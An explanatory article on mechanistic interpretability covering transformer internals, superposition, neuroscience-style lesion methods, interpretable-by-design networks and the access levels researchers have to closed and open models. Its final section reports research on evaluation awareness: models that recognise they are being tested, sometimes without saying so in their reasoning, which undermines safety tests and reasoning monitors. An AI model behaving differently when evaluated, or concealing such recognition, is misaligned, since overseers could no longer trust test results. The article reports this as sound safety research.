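# Mechanistic Interpretability: How Researchers Study the Inside of Neural Networks, and Who Has the Access to Do It

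## What is inside a trained network, and who can look at it

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal representations and computations that produce it. A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications and additions, whose constants a computer has adjusted until the outputs fit a large set of examples. Most testing covers only a network's inputs and outputs. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), explains that two networks can give identical answers but compute them in very different ways, one by a method that holds up on new inputs and the other by a shortcut that fails on them. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to examine the numbers inside the networks, which requires access to them.

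Most of this research concerns transformers, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

### One prompt through a transformer

Given the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", a good model will continue with "Austin". Software first splits the text into tokens, which are units from a fixed vocabulary, often words or pieces of words. For simplicity, we can treat each of the eight words here as one token. A table called the embedding then gives each token a vector, which is a list of numbers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) say in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that this list has hundreds of numbers in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

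These eight vectors are the starting contents of the residual stream, a list of numbers at each token position. Every layer of the transformer adds its output to this list. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had 96 layers. A standard layer has an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP).

The attention part consists of several heads that operate in parallel and move information between positions. One head at the last position, "is", computes a "query" vector for that position and a "key" vector for every position up to and including it. The dot product of the query with each key (the sum of the products of matching entries) gives each position a score, and the softmax function converts these scores into positive weightings that sum to one. Suppose the weighting on "Dallas" is 0.9. The head multiplies the vector at each position by one matrix, averages the results using the weightings,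 multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the product to the residual stream at "is". The added vector is mostly a transformed copy of what the stream held at "Dallas". Elhage and colleagues point out that where a head gets information is entirely separate from what information it moves, because different matrices determine each.

The MLP processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to produce a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to restore the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. In the original transformer, the nonlinear function was ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. MLPs often retrieve facts, according to Barez and colleagues, so an MLP at the "Dallas" position might add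 numbers that represent Texas.

Each part adds to the stream and overwrites nothing, so the vector after the last layer, L, is a plain sum:

h_L = h_0 + (a_1 + m_1) + (a_2 + m_2) + … + (a_L + m_L)

Here h_0 is the embedding, and a_k and m_k are what the attention part and the MLP of layer k contributed. (Real transformers also rescale the vector along the way, a step that researchers usually fold into the neighbouring matrices.)

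A last matrix, the unembedding, converts the final vector at "is" into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. If the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Houston" and "Dallas", with logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities would be about 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

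This sum makes a transformer comparatively easy to analyze piece by piece. Apart from rescaling, the unembedding is linear, so a researcher can calculate how much any single head or MLP added to the logit for "Austin". h_0 also contributes directly. Its direct contribution depends only on the current token, and Elhage and colleagues found that it often reflects simple word-pair statistics, such as the tendency of "Obama" to follow "Barack".

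### Weights, activations and the missing labels

The entries of all those matrices are the network's weights, also called parameters. Training sets them, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the network computes as it processes a particular input (the residual stream, the attention weightings, the neuron values). Changing "Dallas" to "Seattle" in the prompt changes the activations at that word and after it but not the weights, and the answer should become "Olympia". Anyone who has the weights can run the network and record the activations for any prompt.

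Neither set of numbers comes with labels. Engineers choose the architecture and the data, and they write a procedure that repeatedly predicts the next token, measures the error and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. Nobody assigns a number to represent Texas. Barez and colleagues write that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, borrows the researcher Chris Olah's phrase that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". He contrasts them with a food delivery app, which lets a customer tip the driver because a programmer wrote that function.

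The numbers are also hard to read directly for a mathematical reason. One could rotate every vector in the residual stream, adjust the matrices around it to match, and get a network with exactly the same outputs but different numbers in the stream. There is therefore no particular reason for a single entry of a residual-stream vector, such as the 41st, to mean anything. Neurons are different because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which singles out the individual entries. This is one reason researchers hoped that single neurons would have single meanings.

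### Features, circuits and superposition

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found neurons that respond to curves at a particular orientation and others that respond to wheels, car windows or dog heads. These are examples of features, which are properties of the input or of the computation that a network represents. A network often represents a feature as a direction among its activations, meaning a fixed combination of neurons, and the simplest case is a single neuron. The definition is loose. Some researchers count anything that tracks a recognisable property, while Barez and colleagues also require that changing the feature changes the network's behaviour.

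A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. One neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars, and the weights leading into it show that it does this by responding to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. Amodei describes a circuit for the Dallas prompt in which the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and then "Texas" and "capital" together activate "Austin".

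Many other neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. When they generated images to excite the neuron as strongly as possible, they got whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, so it was not responding to some subtle likeness between cats and cars. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to read, because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each could stand for any of 25 relationships.

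InceptionV1's car detector gave a clue to their origin. The next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs, and has no neuron devoted to cars. Olah and colleagues named this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons while still letting later layers separate cars from dogs, as long as the two seldom appear together. The superposition hypothesis is that networks store more features than they have neurons, or more generally dimensions, by letting the features overlap.

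A small example shows how that can work. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in a space of only two dimensions. Three directions in a plane cannot all be at right angles, but they can be spaced evenly, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The overlap between any two of the directions is their dot product, which is the cosine of 120 degrees, or −1/2. Adding the directions of the active features stores them as a single vector. Taking the dot product of that vector with a feature's direction and applying ReLU reads the feature back.

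| Active features | Stored vector | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −1/2, −1/2 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (1/2, √3/2) | 1/2, 1/2, −1 | 1/2, 1/2, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When one feature is active, the overlap produces only negative errors, which ReLU sets to zero, so the readout is exact. When two are active, both are read out at half strength. When all three are active, their directions cancel and the readout is zero. The scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent.

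Networks do learn this arrangement in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it. When the features were active all the time, a network with five dimensions kept the five most important of its twenty features and dropped the rest. As the features became sparser, the network packed in more of them at overlapping angles. A version without ReLU never did this, however sparse the features. In a larger run, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into regular shapes: opposite pairs, triangles like the one above, tetrahedra and pentagons.

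That establishes superposition in toy networks, where the experimenters knew the features because they had designed them. For large language models it remains a hypothesis, and researchers dispute how common it is. Polysemantic neurons are not conclusive evidence of superposition, since Barez and colleagues cite work in which they arose even though the network had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

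### Where the field came from

Researchers studied the inside of neural networks long before anyone called the work mechanistic interpretability. In 1991 Elman studied how the internal state of a small language network changed as it read each word of a sentence. In the mid-2010s researchers inspected neurons by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Between about 2016 and 2019 language researchers heavily used probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations.

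The term "mechanistic interpretability" came from image research. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, credit Olah with coining it to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, the dominant technique at the time, which highlight the pixels that most affected a classification. Saliency maps show which parts of an input matter but not what the network does with them. When Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, language researchers had already been working in the area for years. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers did not engage with these researchers and often rediscovered their results. The term's meaning has been unclear ever since. Some people reserve it for work that tests causes inside the network, others apply it to any study of the internals, and others use it for whatever a certain community publishes, so a paper labeled mechanistic has not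 necessarily tested a cause.

The programme that gave the field its vocabulary began at OpenAI in March 2020 with *Zoom In*, which made three claims and called them speculative. The first was that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second was that weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand. The third, known as universality, was that similar features and circuits form in different networks. Olah and colleagues compared these with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which are still accepted and one of which was badly wrong.

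"Zoom In" supports its three claims unevenly. It gives seven lines of evidence for curve detectors, one of which is that a replacement with hand-set weights behaved similarly. For universality, it reports curve detectors in four image networks and a few similar findings, and it calls this evidence anecdotal. Universality is also the claim that matters most to anyone who cannot access the network they care about, because if it is false, findings from one network may reveal little about another.

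### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

Everything so far assumes that the researcher has the model's weights. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, keeps the weights, and everyone else sends in text and gets text back through an app or a programming interface. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, and then record and alter its activations. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), so researchers can study when a feature appeared and what text gave rise to it. Developers can also grant outsiders levels of access in between, and the level a researcher needs depends on the question.

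Open-weight models are good, but they trail the leading closed models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models lagged by four months on average between January and about May 2026. The gap may be wider than this average suggests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, estimated the lag at four to six months on tests whose contents are public and eight to ten months on those whose contents are private.

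The most capable models are the ones the fewest people can examine, which limits what outside researchers can study. Amodei reports that Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, and estimates that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. Outsiders can read about that work and try the same method on an open model, but they cannot run it on Claude 3 Sonnet because they do not have the weights.

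## Why studying a network is closer to neuroscience than to software analysis

A neural network runs on ordinary computers, but studying one is less like analyzing other software than like doing neuroscience. In ordinary software, an analyst can often trace a fault to specific code. Suppose an online shop charges some customers sales tax twice. The analyst opens the source code, finds a function with a name like "add_tax", and sees that two different parts of the program call it. A written specification confirms that tax should apply once. The programmers kept the payment code in its own module so that they could change it without breaking the rest of the site, which also lets the analyst ignore nearly everything else. The analyst fixes the fault by deleting the line that makes the extra call.

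Sometimes the analyst has only the compiled binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from source code. Compiling usually strips out the names and comments but keeps the functions and the logic, which somebody wrote for a reason. Reverse engineers can often work out what such programs do.

In his June 2022 note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah uses this kind of work as the model for interpretability. He compares a network's weights to the binary, its architecture to the processor that runs the binary, and its activations to the computer's memory while the program runs. A neuron, or a direction among the activations, corresponds to a variable.

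Nobody could understand a language model by listing what it does with every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 4 × 10^37 different prompts of eight tokens. Ordinary programs also have too many possible inputs to list, so reverse engineers read the code, which is a finite description of what the program does with all of them. This suggests studying a network by reading its weights, which are also a finite description. To read them, though, a researcher has to know what the variables stand for. As Olah says, the statement y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. He thinks finding a network's variables is arguably the central task of the field.

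### Where the comparison breaks down

Programmers choose a program's variables and usually give each byte of memory a single meaning, partly because that is easier to think about and partly because processors work on whole bytes. Training doesn't require each neuron to have a single meaning. Olah argues that a layer's nonlinear function often encourages features to line up with single neurons, much as hardware encourages programmers to give each byte one meaning. But he concedes that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated features, and calls this a really tricky problem.

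A network also has no author whose intentions an analyst could guess. The closest thing it has to a specification is the training objective, but knowing that a model was trained to predict the next token doesn't reveal how it finds the capital of a state. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) points out that people understand the hardware, the sequence of matrix multiplications and the objective, but still cannot predict many of the abilities that emerge.

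A network also doesn't have to contain modules. Engineers divide a transformer into layers and heads, but training can spread one task over many of them or use one of them for many tasks. Olah considers this the smaller problem. He says a program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but one whose memory had no coherent variables would be much worse.

If a model answers "Houston" to the Dallas prompt, researchers can't trace the error to a faulty line of code, because nearly every weight in a standard transformer contributes to every answer. A weight can also take part in several circuits, so a change that corrects this answer may make others worse.

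Neuroscientists study a system that nobody designed. The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can understand such a system. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) illustrates them with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might represent the prices as decimal numbers, add the last digits first and carry whatever exceeds nine. At the implementation level, it does this with cogs or silicon. A software analyst can read the algorithm in the code, but a neuroscientist has to infer it from measurements and experiments. So does an interpretability researcher, even one who has a complete list of the weights.

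### Methods with a counterpart in neuroscience

Olah used to doubt that the connection between artificial networks and brains was more than superficial. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), he writes that he changed his mind because he and his collaborators kept finding things inside networks that neuroscientists had already found in brains. His example is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. Some of its neurons respond to a single concept in many kinds of picture. Neuroscientists had earlier found a similar cell in a human brain, which responded to many different photographs of Jennifer Aniston.

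The main methods also correspond.

| In a brain | In a network | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Recording: electrodes or scanners measure the activity of some cells or regions | Activation capture: software saves the activations for a chosen input | What is active, and when |
| Lesion: injury or temporary silencing puts a part out of action | Ablation: the researcher removes or neutralises a component | Whether a behaviour depends on that part |
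| Stimulation: an electric current or light makes cells fire | Steering: the researcher adds to or subtracts from the activations | Whether activity there can change behaviour |
| Multi-voxel pattern analysis: a classifier predicts what a person is looking at from activity in many small blocks of brain tissue | Probe: a classifier predicts a property from the activations | Whether information is present |

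Intervening on a brain and on a network can also produce similar results. When surgeons electrically stimulated a face-selective region of patients' brains, the patients' perception of faces became distorted. In 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude with the activity associated with the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and the model steered conversations towards the bridge.

The two fields also share a limitation. A classifier can show that information is present in a system, but not that the system uses it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of human vision in which a classifier could identify an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, although only some of that activity predicted how people would categorise the object. Language models likewise encode grammatical properties that their task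 does not require.

### What is easier about a network

Olah's *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) lists the reasons his job is much easier than a neuroscientist's. A neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells, has little control over which ones, and can present only so many stimuli before the animal or the cells tire. Olah can record every neuron in a network as it responds to millions of images. The recordings contain no noise, and if he forgets to measure something, he can measure it later in the same neurons.

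A researcher studying a neural network also has its complete wiring. Neuroscientists have spent years trying to map connectomes, the wiring diagrams of brains. The network's weights specify whether each connection excites or inhibits the next neuron, and how strongly, which even a perfect connectome would not reveal.

Interventions on a network are exact and easy to repeat. A researcher can silence one neuron, set it to any value or change a single weight, then undo the change. Olah mentions a team that removed features from a game-playing network so that it could no longer see one enemy but kept its other skills. Researchers can also generate images that excite a neuron as strongly as possible, which helps them separate what the neuron detects from things that tend to appear alongside it.

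Perhaps the biggest difference is that many people can study the same network. Two neuroscientists never have the same mouse brain, and whoever finds an interesting cell soon loses access to it. Everyone who studies InceptionV1 can look up the unit labelled 4c:447 and find the same car detector. (Olah adds that no animal suffers and no ethics board has to approve the work.)

Image networks like InceptionV1 reuse the same weights across the whole image, which greatly reduces the number of distinct neurons. Olah puts the early visual layers of InceptionV1 at about 1,000 neurons, compared with about 150 million in the human primary visual cortex, so a small team can look at every neuron in those layers. This advantage applies less to language models such as GPT-3, which has about 4.7 million MLP neurons.

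Someone who can only send text to a closed model has almost none of these advantages and is worse off than a neuroscientist, who can at least scan a brain.

### The microprocessor experiment

These advantages give researchers better data and better control, but it is not obvious that either leads to understanding. Biologists mapped all the neurons and connections of the tiny worm *C. elegans*, but He and colleagues note that the map alone was not enough to explain the worm's behaviour. This may be because the map lacked the strengths of the connections. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) avoided the problem of missing data by applying the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor, for which they had all the data and already knew how it worked.

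Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A near-identical version ran the Atari games console. Another team had already dissolved the casing of several chips in hot acid, photographed the silicon and worked out how the 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation built from this wiring diagram gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three Atari games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's behaviours, and simulated the first ten seconds of each.

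For the lesion experiment, they disabled each transistor in turn by jamming it "on", then checked whether the chip could still draw the first frame of each game. All three games failed in 1,560 cases, two failed in 200, and only one failed in 186. The remaining lesions, a little under half, made no difference.

Those 186 transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and one game happens to need an operation during start-up that the others do not. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to conclude that some of them are *Donkey Kong* transistors. The result would probably not carry over to a fourth game.

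The other methods also produced plausible findings that explained little:

- The activity of some transistors closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although the examples that Jonas and Kording examined had no direct role in setting it.
- An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one.
- Activity averaged over regions of the chip had rhythms that looked like brain waves and were by-products of the computation.
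- A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the registers (small stores for numbers) affect the accumulator, which holds the results of arithmetic. In *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction.
- Compressing the activity of all the transistors into six patterns revealed the chip's clock and its signal for reading and writing memory. Both are real, but neither explains how the chip processes information.

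Structure of this kind is easy to find in a large dataset. For example, a standard analysis of brain scans once found apparent activity in a dead salmon. An electrical engineering student could explain the chip much better. The chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and switches on the unit that carries it out, for instance by adding the numbers in two registers. That unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. None of the analyses recovered this hierarchy.

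Jonas and Kording blame the methods, since they had all the data they could want. Each game uses a great many operations at once, so researchers learn little from a broken game about which operation a transistor belongs to. They suggest that lesions would have been far more informative if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip ran. Better theories would have helped too, because someone who already suspects that a processor contains adders can look for them.

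People who study networks can fix the first of these problems because they choose the input. For example, they can compare two prompts that differ only in whether they mention Dallas or Seattle, so that most of the computation stays the same. They still need some idea of what to look for. The experiment has limited bearing on networks, because a processor is designed and a single broken part can stop it working. Jonas and Kording also warn against generalising too readily from processors to brains. But they did show that a method can produce tidy, reproducible and misleading results even when the data are complete.

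### What a lesion does and does not show

Neuropsychologists have long argued about what they can infer from brain damage. In a single dissociation, damage to one part impairs task X but not task Y. If ablating an attention head reduces a model's accuracy on state capitals from 90% to 40% and leaves its accuracy on addition at 90%, the head could be part of a mechanism for recalling capitals. But recalling capitals might be the more fragile skill, in which case almost any damage of that size would have the same effect.

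A double dissociation deals with that objection. Damage to part A impairs X but not Y, and damage to part B impairs Y but not X. X cannot be the more fragile skill in general if it survives an injury that impairs Y. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the standard example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. Researchers usually conclude that the two areas work fairly independently.

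That conclusion depends on the assumption that the system has separable modules. *Systemic neuropsychology* points to a substantial older literature showing that double dissociations can arise in distributed systems, including artificial networks, that have no separate components in any strong sense. A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks depend on the network in different ways, but weaker evidence that each has its own mechanism.

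Redundancy causes a different problem. Suppose a network scores 100 as long as either of two components works, and zero if both fail. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that even a very small network can be misleading in this way. They evolved a network with 12 inputs and 6 possible actions to play *Space Invaders*. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play. Then they removed every neuron and every connection, one at a time. The most damaging single cut was to the connection from neuron 0 back to itself. Yet removing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections did little harm.

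To resolve this they also removed parts in combination and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average change in the score when that part is added to the network, taken over every possible order of adding the parts. In the example with two redundant components, whichever is added first raises the score by 100 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 50. By this measure neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the game-playing network. Fakhar and Hilgetag also found a handful of pairs in which a second lesion restored the performance that the first had destroyed, an effect that neuroscientists have also seen in brains. The drawback of the method is the number of combinations, which is 2^N for N parts and over a million for 20, so researchers have to take a sample.

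Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A lesion can establish that changing a component affects a behaviour, which is relevance, but it does not by itself establish what the component does. They use the zebra finch as an example. Suddenly silencing a certain region of its brain disrupts its song at once, but a finch that permanently loses the region soon sings again. The sudden silencing disturbed other circuits downstream, so it exaggerated the region's own contribution to singing. In language models, the error can go the other way. When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components sometimes make up for part of the loss, by an amount that varies between inputs. The measured effect then understates what the head normally does.

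Their remedy is to say in advance what operation a component performs and derive predictions that differ from a rival explanation's, including which internal quantities should change and which should not. An experiment on mice shows how this can work. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region on each side of its brain holds activity that predicts the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to normal. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the wait before the movement. Either side can evidently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side.

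This is one of five principles that Hu and colleagues propose. They also advise researchers to treat the choice of unit (a neuron, a feature or a circuit) as a hypothesis, to distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, to work out how components depend on one another, and to check which parts of an explanation still hold when the task or the training run changes. The paper reports no new experiments, so its value depends on whether others find the principles useful. Its examples make a good case that researchers in both fields have repeatedly mistaken evidence that a component is relevant for evidence of the role it plays.

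In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) disrupted the layers of a 13-billion-parameter model that handles images and text. They gave it the picture-naming and sentence-completion tests that clinicians give to people with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. They had already fitted a statistical model that predicts the location of a patient's injury from the kinds of errors the patient makes. When they applied it to the language model's errors, the predicted injury resembled the real injuries of patients with similar errors more than expected by chance in 67% of the naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence conditions. This is evidence that the language model's errors follow some of the same patterns as the patients' errors, but the researchers say it does not imply a shared mechanism.

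*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that some damaged models resemble some groups of patients, but that a rough match between categories can hide large differences in how many symptoms there are and which ones occur together. Damaging a network also puts it into a state that never occurred in training, so the paper treats the results as a stress test, not as a description of what the damaged component normally does.

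### Testing the tools themselves

If methods can mislead this badly, researchers need a way to find out which ones work. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) proposes that neuroscientists try their tools on artificial networks before trusting them on brains. Lindsay considers networks a better test than a microprocessor because, like brains, they have units that add up weighted inputs from many others, work in parallel, and acquire their abilities by learning. Researchers can also record every part of a network, so they can't suspect an unrecorded region when they fail to explain a result, as neuroscientists can with a brain.

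Lindsay's most surprising argument is that it helps not to know how the network works. Jonas and Kording wanted a system with a known answer. Lindsay worries that researchers who know the answer will, without meaning to, steer the analysis towards it. She would judge a tool by whether its findings lead to predictions that come true, on a scale with four grades:

1. The results are null or impossible to interpret.
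2. They offer some intuition but do not suggest what to do next.
3. They are clear enough to guide a new experiment.
4. The new experiment confirms them.

Suppose a network recognises handwritten digits in noisy images, and a tool separates its activity into patterns that reflect the digit and patterns that reflect the noise. The tool then receives the third grade. If the separation is real, deleting the noise patterns should make the network more accurate, and the tool reaches the fourth only if it does. Lindsay also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and publish every result, because otherwise the failures will stay hidden.

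Measuring selectivity, a popular tool in neuroscience, has done poorly when tested on artificial networks. Neuroscientists have long assumed that a cell that responds strongly and selectively to something must be important for processing it. Lindsay cites several studies of artificial networks in which selectivity mattered much less than this assumption implies, and in some of them strongly selective neurons were associated with worse performance. Other tools, such as those that analyse brain rhythms or random variation between trials, cannot be tested on artificial networks without changing the networks first.

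Not every neuroscientist welcomes the connection. In 2026 Olah gave a keynote at Cosyne, a large computational neuroscience conference, and asked the audience to help study language models. *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026), a neuroscientist's account of the event, accepts that language models are easier to study than brains and that failing to understand them would be a bad sign for understanding the brain. The author still thinks Olah misjudged the audience, because many of the people who wanted to study intelligent systems have already left for AI research, and those who remain mostly want to understand animals.

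### Networks that people can read

The comparison with neuroscience has limits. A network is fully specified mathematically, so anyone with its weights can compute exactly what it will do, which nobody can do for a brain. Researchers can also build networks to be readable from the start, which makes studying them somewhat more like analyzing software.

The most direct way to get a network with a known algorithm is to compile it from a program. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that takes code written in RASP, a small language designed around the operations of a transformer, and turns it into transformer weights. Each variable in the program gets its own direction in the residual stream, at right angles to the others, so there is no superposition. The resulting transformer has an author, a specification and a known algorithm, so researchers can run an interpretability method on it and check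 whether the method recovers the program. *Tracr* compares developing methods without such tests to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar shape.

However, compiled transformers are much tidier than trained ones, so a method that works on them could still fail on a trained model. The paper also states that nobody is likely to compile a full language model this way. Later researchers have tried to make compiled transformers more like trained ones. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) converts them into versions whose weights are distributed like those of trained models.

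Researchers can also let a network learn but constrain it to learn something simpler. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao and colleagues trained transformers while forcing the vast majority of the weights to be zero. This leaves each neuron with only a few connections, which a researcher can follow. The circuits for particular tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense transformer that predicted text equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights could be explained individually, which was not true of the dense models used for comparison.

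These networks show that training does not have to produce a network people can't read. For a network of a given size, more readability means less capability, although Gao and colleagues found that making the networks larger improves the trade-off. Sparse networks also do not directly explain the dense models that already exist. Gao and colleagues hope to train a sparse model whose internal representations match those of a particular dense one, so that people could study the sparse model instead. Researchers would then have to check that the two models compute their answers in the same way.

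## How much access each kind of question needs

Most of the methods described so far require a researcher to record or change a network's activations. Many questions about a model need less access, and some need more. Anyone can find out whether a model gives bad tax advice by asking it tax questions, but finding out which documents led it to give that advice requires the training data.

The table lists eight levels of access, roughly from least to most. Researchers call text-only access black-box, partial access to the internals grey-box, and full access to the activations, weights and gradients white-box. A gradient measures how much a result would change if a particular weight or activation changed slightly.

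| Level | What it permits | What it rules out | Who usually has it in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Sending prompts and reading the answers | Seeing which other answers were nearly as likely | Any user |
| Log-probabilities | Seeing the probabilities of alternative tokens | Seeing how the model computed them | Users of some closed models; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Raw reasoning text | Reading the steps a model writes before its answer | Detecting anything it computes but does not write | Some invited evaluators of closed models; anyone running an open-weight model |
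| Fine-tuning through an interface | Testing whether further training brings out hidden abilities | Seeing what the training changed inside | Customers of some closed models; anyone running an open-weight model |
| Reading activations | Testing what information is present | Testing whether the model uses it | Developers' staff; users of open-weight models |
| Changing activations | Ablation, steering and other tests of causes | Reading the connections between components | Developers' staff; users of open-weight models |
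| Weights and gradients | Tracing connections, searching efficiently for inputs that cause failures, retraining in any way | Finding out when a behaviour arose and from what text | Developers' staff; anyone who downloads an open-weight model |
| Training data and checkpoints | Dating a behaviour and looking for its source | Seeing what the finished network computes, unless the weights come too | Developers' staff; anyone, for a fully open model |

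People do not always get these kinds of access in order. Outside evaluators of a closed model, for example, sometimes see its raw reasoning but not its log-probabilities.

### What the main interfaces expose

A log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a possible next token. In the earlier example, "Austin" had a probability of 0.867, so its log-probability is about −0.14. Every language model computes these numbers, but the main providers of closed models now share few of them.

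OpenAI's guide *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they have set the model's reasoning effort to "none". That setting is available on GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Anthropic lets developers send Claude requests written for OpenAI's software. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company ignores requests for log-probabilities and always returns that field empty.

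Google has both expanded and reduced access to log-probabilities. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced that they had been added to Gemini on Vertex AI, and presented them as a way to see why the model chose one word over another. Later, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt, a user of Google's developer forum, asked why newer models no longer returned them. Someone replied that this was intended and applied to all the 3.X models, but did not give a reason or mention Gemini 4.

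Providers also limit access to the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Anthropic's interface can return a summary of Claude's reasoning. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it gave several outside organisations the original reasoning text, under security controls.

### One question at every level

It matters whether a model represents that someone is testing it, because a safety test is only useful if the model behaves the same way outside the test. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) mention an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model talked about being in a test so often that the results were unreliable.

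A researcher with access only to a model's text can ask it afterwards whether the conversation was a test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, did this with two versions of Claude. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports that the detection rate rose from 12.5% for Opus 4.5 to 45.5% for Opus 4.6, while the rate at which the model brought up the subject unprompted fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. Someone who counted only the unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware. The answers to a direct question are not conclusive either, since the question itself may have suggested the idea.

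**Log-probabilities** turn a yes-or-no answer into a graded one, though only for questions the researcher chose to ask. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 1%. Someone who sees only text would have to sample the answer about 2,500 times to estimate that figure with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, whereas a single log-probability gives it directly.

**Raw reasoning text.** Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a second language model search the reasoning for statements such as "this looks like a test". Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau gave six open-weight models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark and sampled three responses to each. For every model, at least 93.9% of responses contained no sign of awareness. But Donnelly and colleagues point out that this method gives only a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without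 writing that down.

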